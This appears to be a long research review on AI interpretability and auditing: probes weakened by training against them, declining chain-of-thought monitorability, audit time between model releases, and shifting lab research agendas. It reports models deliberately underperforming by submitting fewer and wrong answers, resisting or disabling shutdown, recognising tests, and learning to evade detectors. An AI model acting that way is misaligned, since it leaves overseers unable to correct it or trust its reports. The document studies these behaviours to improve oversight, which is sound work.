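| Problem | Original probe, before training | Original probe, after using its score only as a reward | Original probe, after training directly against it | New probe, after training directly against the original |
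|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers | 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |

After direct training, the original probe was nearly useless, even though the information it had read was still there. A developer who kept using it would see reassuringly low scores without knowing whether the behaviour had stopped. The title of another paper, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), states the same problem.

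Longer training made the harmfulness results worse. After 400 updates of direct training, the original probe's AUROC on one model was 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than safe ones. Using the score only as a reward preserved the probe's accuracy much better, but with extended training the model's answers turned into unhelpful long moralising passages or repeated refusals, both of which earned low harmfulness scores. Even the best versions from shorter runs refused 14% to 20% of safe requests on one test, compared with 2% for the original models.

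Training a new probe did not always recover the concept. In an experiment with photographs of birds, a standard method for erasing a concept left both the original probe and a new one of the same kind performing close to chance at one layer, but a more flexible probe still detected the concept almost perfectly. An auditor who tried only the simpler probes would have wrongly concluded that the concept was gone.

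Fel told Booth that larger models should be easier to read because they represent concepts more cleanly, but the paper leaves open whether its mostly favourable monitoring results will hold for frontier models and much longer training runs. The harmfulness checks used a single run per setting.

### The critics' answer

Some safety researchers call training against such detectors "the most forbidden technique" and worry that it would undermine audits. A developer who distrusts a model's behaviour can read its chain of thought, and one who distrusts the chain of thought can read the activations. If training has also pushed the activations to look good, the developer has nothing deeper to read. Earlier research has also found that models can come to evade white-box detectors.

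Goodfire's main answer is that a new probe usually recovers what the old one lost. However, training a new probe requires labelled examples. Fel and colleagues had these because they were studying cheating and harmful answers that they could recognise. For a problem nobody has identified, an auditor has no such examples and cannot tell that the old probe has failed. This is a serious weakness for Amodei's purpose. If the developer then trains against the new probe too, the same difficulty returns.

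Supporters reply that all training uses an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that developers already accept the risk when they reward behaviour. They add that interpretability is a collection of tools, so training against a cheating probe might ruin that probe but leave a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a deception probe intact. This is plausible, but the checks in the table cover only the concepts the researchers penalised, so they don't show how far the damage spreads.

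Activations may become less readable even if developers don't train on them directly. Fel and colleagues note that developers already change rewards and other settings when they notice cheating, which puts indirect pressure on whatever revealed the cheating. Amodei's rule about repeated use is meant to limit this pressure.

The two sides disagree more about frontier models than about research. Small experiments like Goodfire's are the only way to learn which methods damage which tools, and Amodei's rules allow them. For a model about to be deployed, his caution about direct training still looks right. If a developer trains on an internal signal, these results support using the score only as a reward and testing the finished model with tools that were not used in its training.

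### Written reasoning reveals less

The argument over training on internals matters more because developers are losing another source of evidence, the model's chain of thought. Reading it takes no special tools and has exposed a good deal of misconduct, but it helps only while the text reflects what the model is doing.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models' reasoning used words such as "marinade" and "watchers" far more often than normal, in ways that were difficult to interpret. In one case, a model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five of them and changed two to wrong answers. A monitor could have caught this by comparing the model's reasoning with its submitted answers, provided the model kept writing down its real reasoning.

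The two findings that Lindsey cited about later models make this less safe to assume, though they measure different things. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor is about how informative the model's written reasoning is. Anthropic's finding is about Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that can work through a problem this way could also work through a plan, so there is less reason to expect a harmful plan to appear in the text. The finding doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 conceals anything.

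When reading a model's chain of thought finds fewer problems, white-box methods become more necessary but no more effective. For example, suppose that reading the chain of thought finds 60% of serious problems, a white-box audit finds 40%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 76%, including 16 percentage points that only the white-box audit catches. If reading the chain of thought finds only 30%, the white-box audit still finds 40%, but it is now the only method that catches 28% of all problems, and the combined total falls to 58%. To bring the total back to 76%, the white-box audit would have to find about 66%.

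White-box methods could become harder to check if models write down less of their reasoning. Researchers would have fewer labelled examples for testing lie detectors, and fewer chances to confirm their interpretation of a model's activations against what the model wrote.

Some evidence suggests that unspoken reasoning can remain readable inside a model. Anthropic used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 in a scenario where the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning a test. According to The Decoder, the NLA text described the situation as a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model. In ten of 16 evaluations, NLA readings showed the model recognizing a test more than 5% of the time. The rate of recognition in its written output was near zero in most of the evaluations.

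So the NLA picked up this belief even though the model didn't state it. But the idea of being tested is fairly simple, and a model may represent it at many points in a conversation. A plan that a model works out without writing it down could involve several steps spread over many layers and tokens, and a description of a single activation might capture only one of them.

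## How much time there is before deployment

A tool that could follow a model's unspoken plans would help only if it worked before the model was deployed. How much time researchers have to get it working depends on which model and which use they have in mind.

### Staff get the model first

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour review, and offered it to selected organisations in April. The general public got a successor, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after the internal release. Auditors therefore had one day before staff were using the model, and another five to nine weeks before outsiders were. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a good part of its lead over competitors. A company can evidently delay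 public release for months if it wants to.

Internal deployment is a more important deadline for powerful AI than public release, because a model can do a great deal of damage inside the company that built it. It may write the code for a safety monitor or prepare the data that will train its successor. Anthropic described this risk to investors on 26 October, in the registration statement for its stock-market listing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company wrote that misaligned behaviour during internal use could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models, and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. If an audit finds a serious fault after the model has spent six weeks in internal use, the company also has to work out what the model did during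 that time.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's former safety goals, contains the rules it set in February. They were much stricter about public release than about internal deployment. Anthropic would audit a model before public release if the model was significantly more capable than any in its last Risk Report. For an internal model that might pose notable new risks, even one doing fully autonomous research on a large scale, it promised an audit only "within a reasonable period" after deployment, without giving a number of days. The official responsible for the company's scaling policy could allow temporary internal deployment before the audit was complete, and Anthropic wrote that this official "usually will".

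There is a reasonable case for this order, since staff use exposed several problems in Mythos Preview that the 24-hour review had missed. But those problems came to light because the model misbehaved on real systems. That is a much worse way to learn about a model that can outwit its overseers than about one that cleans up too much after its edits.

By the end of November, Anthropic had become more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to assess the risks before internal deployment or even before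 training.

### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts run from early 2027 to about 2050, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things.

In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It is referring to fields where fast progress could threaten international security, including weapons development and AI itself. Someone who put the chance at 10% could honestly call that outcome plausible. Because the claim is about research, it could come true before AI matches experts in most other intellectual work.

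In an update to the roadmap on 5 May 2026, Anthropic explained why it doubted that it could soon isolate its computer networks. It referred to "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed", which means between May 2027 and May 2028. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives similar dates for a related milestone. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation builds the next without human help. In his November essay he wrote that models could not yet do this but might be able to "in the near future".

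In the amended version of its stock-market filing, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition concerns how fast models are improving, so Anthropic could cross this threshold with models that are still worse than experts at many things. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the statement concerned future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data.

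It is hard to judge how much weight to give a sentence like this. Companies use the risk section of a filing to list nearly anything that might hurt investors, so "may" commits them to very little. But a false statement there carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches points out, and some outside evidence also supports taking the sentence seriously. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Interpretability research would have to speed up just as much to keep up, which is possible, since AI agents can run experiments in that field too. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always noticed such accelerations immediately, so auditors might find out late that they have less time.

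*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimated that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The authors' forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, bases its forecasts partly on this measure. If the trend continued for a year, models could complete tasks six to eight times as long. Any date for powerful AI drawn from the trend also depends on how long a task a model must complete to count as powerful, and there is no obvious threshold.

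Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Half of that is 40%, so these experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

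Its definition of AGI is also very demanding, because the AI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI might automate most AI research in 2028 and still negotiate worse than a very good human negotiator in 2045, in which case Anthropic and the panel could both be right. They probably still disagree somewhat, because few people who expected automated AI research in 2028 would expect AI to need two more decades to reach that level in the other occupations.

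Planning for an average of these dates would be a mistake. Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2048. A reliable audit that was ready in 2035 would be nine years ahead of the average date, 2044, but would still have a 20% chance of coming seven years too late. The late forecasts make it more likely that interpretability will have time to mature, but they offer little reassurance about the case in which it doesn't.

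### One audit after another

A single date for powerful AI is also a misleading deadline because companies release a series of models, each a little stronger than most before it. Each new model needs its own audit, since further training can introduce new faults. The table shows Anthropic's main releases between June and November 2026.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous release |
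|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 39 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 21 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

The average gap is 38 days. The tasks that models can complete would become 21% to 24% longer in that time, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate. Anthropic also released the smaller models Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026).

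Not every release advances the frontier. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 performs at about the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, so the 21-day gap in September makes progress look faster than it was. Under the February rules, a model about as capable as its predecessors might not have needed a full audit before release. Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 anyway and had two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, test it. That was sensible, because a model can develop a serious fault without becoming more capable, as happened with the ChatGPT update that flattered users.

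Auditors can have longer with a model than the gap between releases, because a company can start examining the next model before it releases the current one. It can also examine early versions during training, as Anthropic did when it searched the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. But a company that releases a model every 38 days needs between nine and ten audits a year to cover every release. If a thorough white-box audit took 60 days, one team working on one model at a time could complete six.

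A second team would solve that problem, but each audit would still take 60 days. If the company released every model 30 days after finishing it, both teams would report 30 days after release. To finish sooner, the company would have to divide each audit among more people or automate it, but some steps can't start until others finish. For example, an auditor can't look for the cause of a strange behavior before someone has noticed it.

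Outside evaluators have a harder time, because they test models from several companies and the releases come in clusters. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists six models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November, counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one. An evaluator staffed for an average month could have been badly short of people that month.

Release dates also lag behind what a company has built. By the end of November, Anthropic was holding back models newer than the ones it sold. While it does this, auditing its best public model reveals little about the most capable model in use inside the company.

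### What has to be rebuilt for each model

Black-box tests are largely ready when a new model is finished. Evaluators can reuse the prompts and simulated tasks they gave the previous model, although they may need harder tasks, and the new model may recognise any old ones it saw in training.

White-box tools don't carry over so easily, because they depend on how one particular model arranges its activations. In the toy model with three-number activations, the cat direction was [0.8, 0, 0.35] and the threshold was 0.5. Suppose a newly trained model represents cats mainly with its second number, so that a text about cats produces [0.2, 0.8, 0.4]. The old probe gives it

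0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.16 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.30

which is below the threshold. If a text about tax law now produces [0.9, 0.1, 0.3], it scores 0.72 + 0 + 0.105, or about 0.83. The probe would report that the tax text was about cats and the cat text was not. It would run without any error message, so nobody would notice unless they tested it on texts they had already labelled.

The table gives the work that a completely new model would require.

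| Tool | What researchers can reuse | What they have to make again |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or steering direction | The labelled or paired texts | The direction, the choice of layer and the threshold |
| Sparse autoencoder | The training method and texts | The whole dictionary, and a label for every feature of interest |
| Natural language autoencoder | The training method, texts and example summaries | Both the verbaliser and the reconstructor, for each chosen layer |
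| Descriptions of neurons | The agents and tests that produce them | The descriptions |

Probes are the quickest to replace. Researchers run the stored texts through the new model, record the activations and fit a new direction. Sparse autoencoders take far more computing power, and researchers then have to work out which of the new features represent deception or cheating. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) probably need the most computing power to rebuild for a frontier model, since the verbaliser and the reconstructor are both copies of that model. Researchers may also have to train several before they find a useful layer. So the tools that have helped researchers learn the most about unspoken motives are also likely to take the longest to prepare.

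When a company trains an existing model further instead of training a new one from scratch, the activations usually change less, and the old tools may still work. Researchers still have to check, because Goodfire's probe for cheating lost some accuracy even when training used its score only as a reward. Checking requires labelled examples, which are scarce for deception.

Researchers can save time by building the tools on an early version of a model and adjusting them as training continues. But a fault that appears in the last stage of training would then get the least attention, and the tools used to look for it would fit the model least well. Anthropic plans to begin pre-training a new model in January 2027. Because pre-training determines much of how a model represents concepts, Anthropic will soon have to rebuild its tools from scratch.

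### A goal with a date

Anthropic once set itself a deadline for this work. On 19 February 2026, it published a roadmap goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", named after the document that sets out how it wants Claude to behave, with a target date of 1 October. The roadmap is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the company hoped that making its goals public would push departments to cooperate.

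As part of the goal, Anthropic would keep the public constitution up to date and check a sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with that constitution. It would also conduct alignment assessments, which are audits of how a model behaves and what it tends to do. Anthropic would use interpretability alongside other techniques in these assessments, aiming for "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to test its own arguments thoroughly, probably by running the audits on models that it had deliberately misaligned.

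Anthropic had only moderate confidence of meeting the interpretability parts of this goal, which came with a warning that such work might not be finished before a new model's first release. A revision on 10 July kept the target date and the warning, and its only change was to when the company had to update the public constitution.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal and published a mixed assessment of its own work. It had kept the constitution up to date. Interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, and all recent system cards included evidence from it. Anthropic had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had stopped routinely running the new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

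Whether Anthropic met the interpretability part is a matter of judgement. The aim was to learn something that behavioural tests could not reveal, but Anthropic reported only that it used interpretability and published the results. The system cards contain fair evidence that it succeeded at least some of the time, since NLAs showed that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but never said so. But Anthropic did not report whether it had finished the white-box work on each model before releasing it, although in February it had named the risk that this work would not finish in time.

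Another goal that Anthropic closed on the same day was much easier to judge. It had promised an internal method for breaking its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in that goal too, and completed it almost three months early. Its automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

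Automation might therefore fit a long audit into a short window, but the red-teaming system's speed may not carry over to finding unknown faults inside a model. The red-teaming system had a clear test of success, because a safeguard either stopped an attack or let it through. An agent looking for an unknown fault has no such test. The interpretability goal also lacked one, because Anthropic never specified how much extra signal would be enough or how anyone would measure it.

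Anthropic said it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would do most for alignment. It explicitly kept only the promise to update the public constitution within 90 days. According to the roadmap, the company still expects to have consistent, systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate research, perhaps in early 2027. None of the dated goals remaining on 19 October mentions interpretability.

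## How the main research teams have revised their aims

About six weeks after Anthropic retired the goal for which it had set a deadline, its interpretability team announced a change in plans. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Both teams had hoped to understand neural networks completely but have moved towards narrower work on safety.

These changes are evidence of what the researchers think they can achieve before powerful AI is deployed. People who have spent years on an approach usually know its weaknesses and have some reason to keep defending it, so their decision to cut back is informative. But the two decisions weren't independent. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic commented on a draft of DeepMind's announcement, which used one of his team's projects as its main example. A team's plans also depend on its employer's needs.

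### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task, which it can try on a current model to check its progress towards that goal. In this case, the task might be to take a model that already behaves differently in tests and suppress the difference.

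Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's team steered the model against this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. The steering direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite years of work on them. The researchers understood very little of the model's internals but could still partly repair a test that had stopped working.

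Nanda and colleagues also advise researchers to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which could look like an attempt to preserve itself. The team read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

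That explanation may not cover other models. Palisade, another research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team couldn't investigate those models further because it had no access to their internals. The investigation of Gemini also depended on the model writing down its real reasoning, and Lindsey expects that kind of evidence to become less useful.

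Nanda and colleagues had two main reasons for the change. Models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks, so researchers no longer had to rely on much simpler stand-ins. They were also disappointed by how little progress anyone had made on reverse-engineering, and they listed several obstacles:

- SAEs leave out part of a model's activations, and this error shows no sign of going away.
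- When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, so the experiment gives a misleading picture of what the first part was doing.
- Agents take many steps and use outside tools, which makes the process that researchers have to explain much more complicated.
- Models designed to be readable from the start show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with frontier models.

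The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it had made serious tactical mistakes. It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations using only a few features, but nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be or what reducing it would allow researchers to do. The team learned far more by testing SAEs on practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where plain probes did better.

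The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for. By working on them less, it gave up some of its effort to find problems nobody has named. However, SAEs helped little in the AuditBench comparison.

Proxy tasks have a weakness too, because a method can do well on one without achieving the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only open admissions. They recommend that researchers keep looking for such gaps, though finding them depends on someone thinking of them.

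The team also accepts that its understanding of models will remain incomplete. Introducing an interview recorded in July 2025, the podcaster Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods filling the gaps. That would greatly improve monitoring, but an auditor would still have to worry about which concepts were in the missing 10%.

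### Anthropic's shift to present-day safety work

Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term agenda of breaking models down into parts that people can understand, then describing how those parts work together to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the previous year, towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

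The team's two main practical priorities are to monitor for misalignment that models don't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root causes. Lindsey argues that safety work already needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour after it happens, to catch it during training and deployment, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

The argument for monitoring is that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. The team therefore wants to improve white-box monitors, measure how well they work and use them. Measuring them may be the hardest step, because researchers still have few reliable examples of deception to test a monitor on.

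The case for tracing causes comes from real incidents, including Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents and another during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have put significant effort into investigating them. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision. The company also needs to explain the causes publicly in terms that people outside the field can follow.

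The team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but now at several levels of abstraction. For example, researchers might explain a refusal by showing that the model believed it was in a test, without identifying every neuron that produced the belief. This explanation is less complete than the old agenda aimed for, but it may be enough for a developer to conclude that the refusal is weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

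Lindsey's five-person team was already working this way in 2025. Nanda and colleagues say the team chooses an interesting behaviour and tries many tools on it until the researchers work out what is going on. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking the result but not very helpful during the research. He therefore disagrees with DeepMind about how closely tasks should guide research, though both now want the research to be useful sooner.

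The dates in the update leave little time before Amodei's deadline of "by 2027". The update's period of 6 to 18 months, counted from 3 December 2026, runs from June 2027 to June 2028. Read strictly, the deadline passed four weeks after the announcement. If it extends to the end of 2027, it still covers only a little more than half of that period. In May 2026, Anthropic said powerful AI might be developed in almost the same period, between May 2027 and May 2028.

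The new priorities also include more work on problems that appear after deployment. Much of this work begins after the checkup that Amodei described would have ended. However, monitoring during training can find a fault before anyone uses the model, and knowing what caused one incident may help auditors examine the next model.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind's announcement within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argued that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully, and that this effort was far from over. This was his own opinion, not the position of OpenAI's team.

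Gao compares narrow experiments on a model to finding a bug by making the program print messages at various points. Each message reveals a little, and the programmer can easily build a wrong picture from them. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, often exposes several false assumptions at once. He thinks fully understanding models would help in the same way, especially with questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

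Gao's other main argument is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. A developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. If a steering direction makes a model more honest and nobody knows why, it may fail on the next model without warning. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

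He can also cite a result from 2022, when researchers explained how a small language model did one simple task. But their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation left out the model's neurons altogether.

OpenAI's researchers have since trained sparse models, in which most of the connections between units are zero. In these models, they can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A researcher can often fully understand one of the resulting circuits in a day.

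They test a circuit by replacing the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over ordinary text, so that those units carry no information about the current prompt. If the model can still do the task, the circuit is enough to explain how, at least on the examples tested. The 2022 researchers averaged over examples of the task itself, which is an easier test because those averages can still carry some information about the task.

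This is impressive progress on small models, but it doesn't yet help anyone audit Claude or Gemini. OpenAI trained new sparse models to be readable, so their circuits don't explain the models people already use. Gao concedes that neurons picked at random from the rest of a sparse model are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. He next aims to build a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He hopes that studying it would show researchers how to build a readable GPT-2, and that they could connect sparse models to small parts of existing models.

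Every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding that Gao and his colleagues can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of ways to measure progress. It also means that no current technique comes close to the understanding an auditor would need to rule out hidden deception.

One commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of even one answer would require proving that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If Gao would accept good but uncertain answers, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a strong objection to the word "fully", but it doesn't settle how much uncertain answers could improve. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue.

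Another commenter gave what may be the best safety argument for Gao's programme. When developers use a pragmatic detector to decide what to change, they create pressure for the model to evade it, as happened with Goodfire's original probes after direct training. A developer who understood the cause of a problem could fix it there, and that understanding might also be harder to evade. The blogger Yogesh makes a related complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* about tools that describe activations in words. An auditor who uses them to monitor a model's thoughts may be reading fabricated ones.

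### Goodfire's optimism

Goodfire compares its aims to ordinary software engineering too. It wants developers to be able to find problems in a model, trace them to their causes and repair them precisely. Cammarata, whose neuron results are the company's best evidence that this is possible, thinks the outlook for the field may be "far better than we thought".

Goodfire would profit if customers and investors agreed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's interest also makes it harder to treat praise from its staff as independent. The measurements could still be right, and researchers outside Goodfire have confirmed some of them.

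thezvi quotes an observer who found that the most excited readers were OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought the results were "fine". Gao has more reason than most to welcome evidence that full understanding is possible, so his lack of excitement suggests the results changed less than the headlines implied.

### Should the money go elsewhere?

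Some sceptics think interpretability deserved much less attention from the start. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement had left it out of a list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety that included making society more resistant to harm from AI. The commenter thought reverse-engineering had dominated for years because the community admired its leading figures too much, and that its disappointing results were entirely foreseeable.

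AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* explains why someone might have foreseen these revised aims. People can't explain in detail how they make their own decisions, and frontier models may be comparably complex. A model can take up a terabyte and may have no explanation that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. This argument is strong against trying to explain a whole model, but much weaker against using a probe or a steering direction, which only has to pick out one useful fact.

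The field's record gives the sceptics some support. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the field received tens of millions of dollars after early successes in 2023. Researchers then found that different teams' maps of the same model did not match, and that features were much vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

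*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to sceptics partly with examples of analysis that led to better models, such as a discovery about how image models use certain tokens. Such examples give an AI company a good reason to fund interpretability, but they are a weaker reason for someone whose aim is safety, since a better image model is not necessarily safer.

A critic of DeepMind's announcement made nearly the opposite complaint, that safety researchers had become too willing to settle for small improvements. The critic thought that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their theories or finished them on a ten-year schedule. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements and that these can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

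Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they disagree among themselves about how many. They think too many already do, because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good on a practical problem. They find it hard to tell whether too many researchers work on reverse-engineering in particular.

The blind audits suggest a reasonable way to divide funding for Amodei's goal. Black-box tools were better at finding hidden behaviours, so they should get a large share of any auditing budget. White-box tools were better at explaining a behaviour that auditors had already noticed and at detecting unspoken beliefs, so they are worth funding too. Full reverse-engineering has done little for audits so far, and the case for funding it depends on how likely it is to succeed and how soon.

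### Out of reach or too late?

The teams may have changed their plans because they believe researchers will never fully understand a frontier model, or only that researchers won't do so before powerful AI arrives. Either belief would lead a team to choose more practical projects today, but the two have different implications for policy.

Amodei's proposals for buying time would greatly improve the chance of reaching full understanding before powerful AI arrives if the problem is lateness, but would barely help if researchers can't achieve it anyway. Suppose full understanding has a 50% chance of being achievable and, if it is, a 10% chance of arriving before powerful AI. Its overall chance of arriving in time is then 5%. If AI companies slowed down enough to raise the 10% to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 25%. The overall chance would also start at 5% if full understanding were only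 5% likely to be achievable but certain to arrive in time if it were, and then slowing down wouldn't raise it.

DeepMind's team mostly thinks that full understanding is out of reach. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic world in which it could give robust guarantees. The obstacles his team lists are technical, and they would still want research with quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away. But they also give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives within two to five years, and they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time and investment.

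Lindsey's reasons fit a third explanation at least as well, which is that safety teams need help now with monitoring and investigations, and researchers who work on these have less time for decomposing models. A team could put the immediate work first even if it expected researchers to fully understand models in 2035. The 6-to-18-month horizon suggests that Anthropic's researchers feel short of time, but it is weak evidence about whether they think the old goal is achievable.

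Even the defenders of full understanding give little reason to expect it by 2027 or 2028. Gao admits that it might not be possible and gives no date for frontier models. The commenter who thought full understanding could still come in time meant that current research "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Ten years from December 2025 is a few months past the end of Amodei's 5-to-10-year range.

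The sources therefore support the claim that full understanding of AI models will come too late more strongly than the claim that it will never come. Both sides' expectations are consistent with it arriving after powerful AI, unless AI systems do much of the research. The claim that it will never come rests on obstacles that Gao and Cammarata are still trying to overcome.

Neither possibility rules out Amodei's 2027 goal, because detecting most problems requires much less than full understanding. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists both Amodei and Nanda among the names associated with pragmatic interpretability. The practical work both teams have chosen may well help auditors find more problems. But neither team now puts most of its hopes in a complete account of a model, which would have been the most direct way to show that an audit had missed nothing.

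## What a realistic timeline would require

If nobody will have a complete account of how a frontier model works before powerful AI is deployed, a developer who claims that its audits find most major problems needs other evidence, most obviously a record of finding such problems in tests. Working out what it would take to build that record gives a rough idea of how much work remains and how long it might take.

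### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three for future models at its AI Safety Level 4, which it had not yet defined but expected to cover models that could, for example, do AI research on their own. All three assume that the developer can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe, or that it could behave well in tests and sabotage work later. One sketch relies on interpretability, another on limiting the harm that a hostile model could do, and the third on showing that training gave the model no incentive to become hostile.

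In the interpretability sketch, the developer trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of the model and lists human concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans. Researchers find the matching features and sort them by how alarming they are. A feature for deception is moderately concerning, because it may be active in many harmless conversations. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is highly concerning, and if it activates while someone is using the model, the developer ends the session. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

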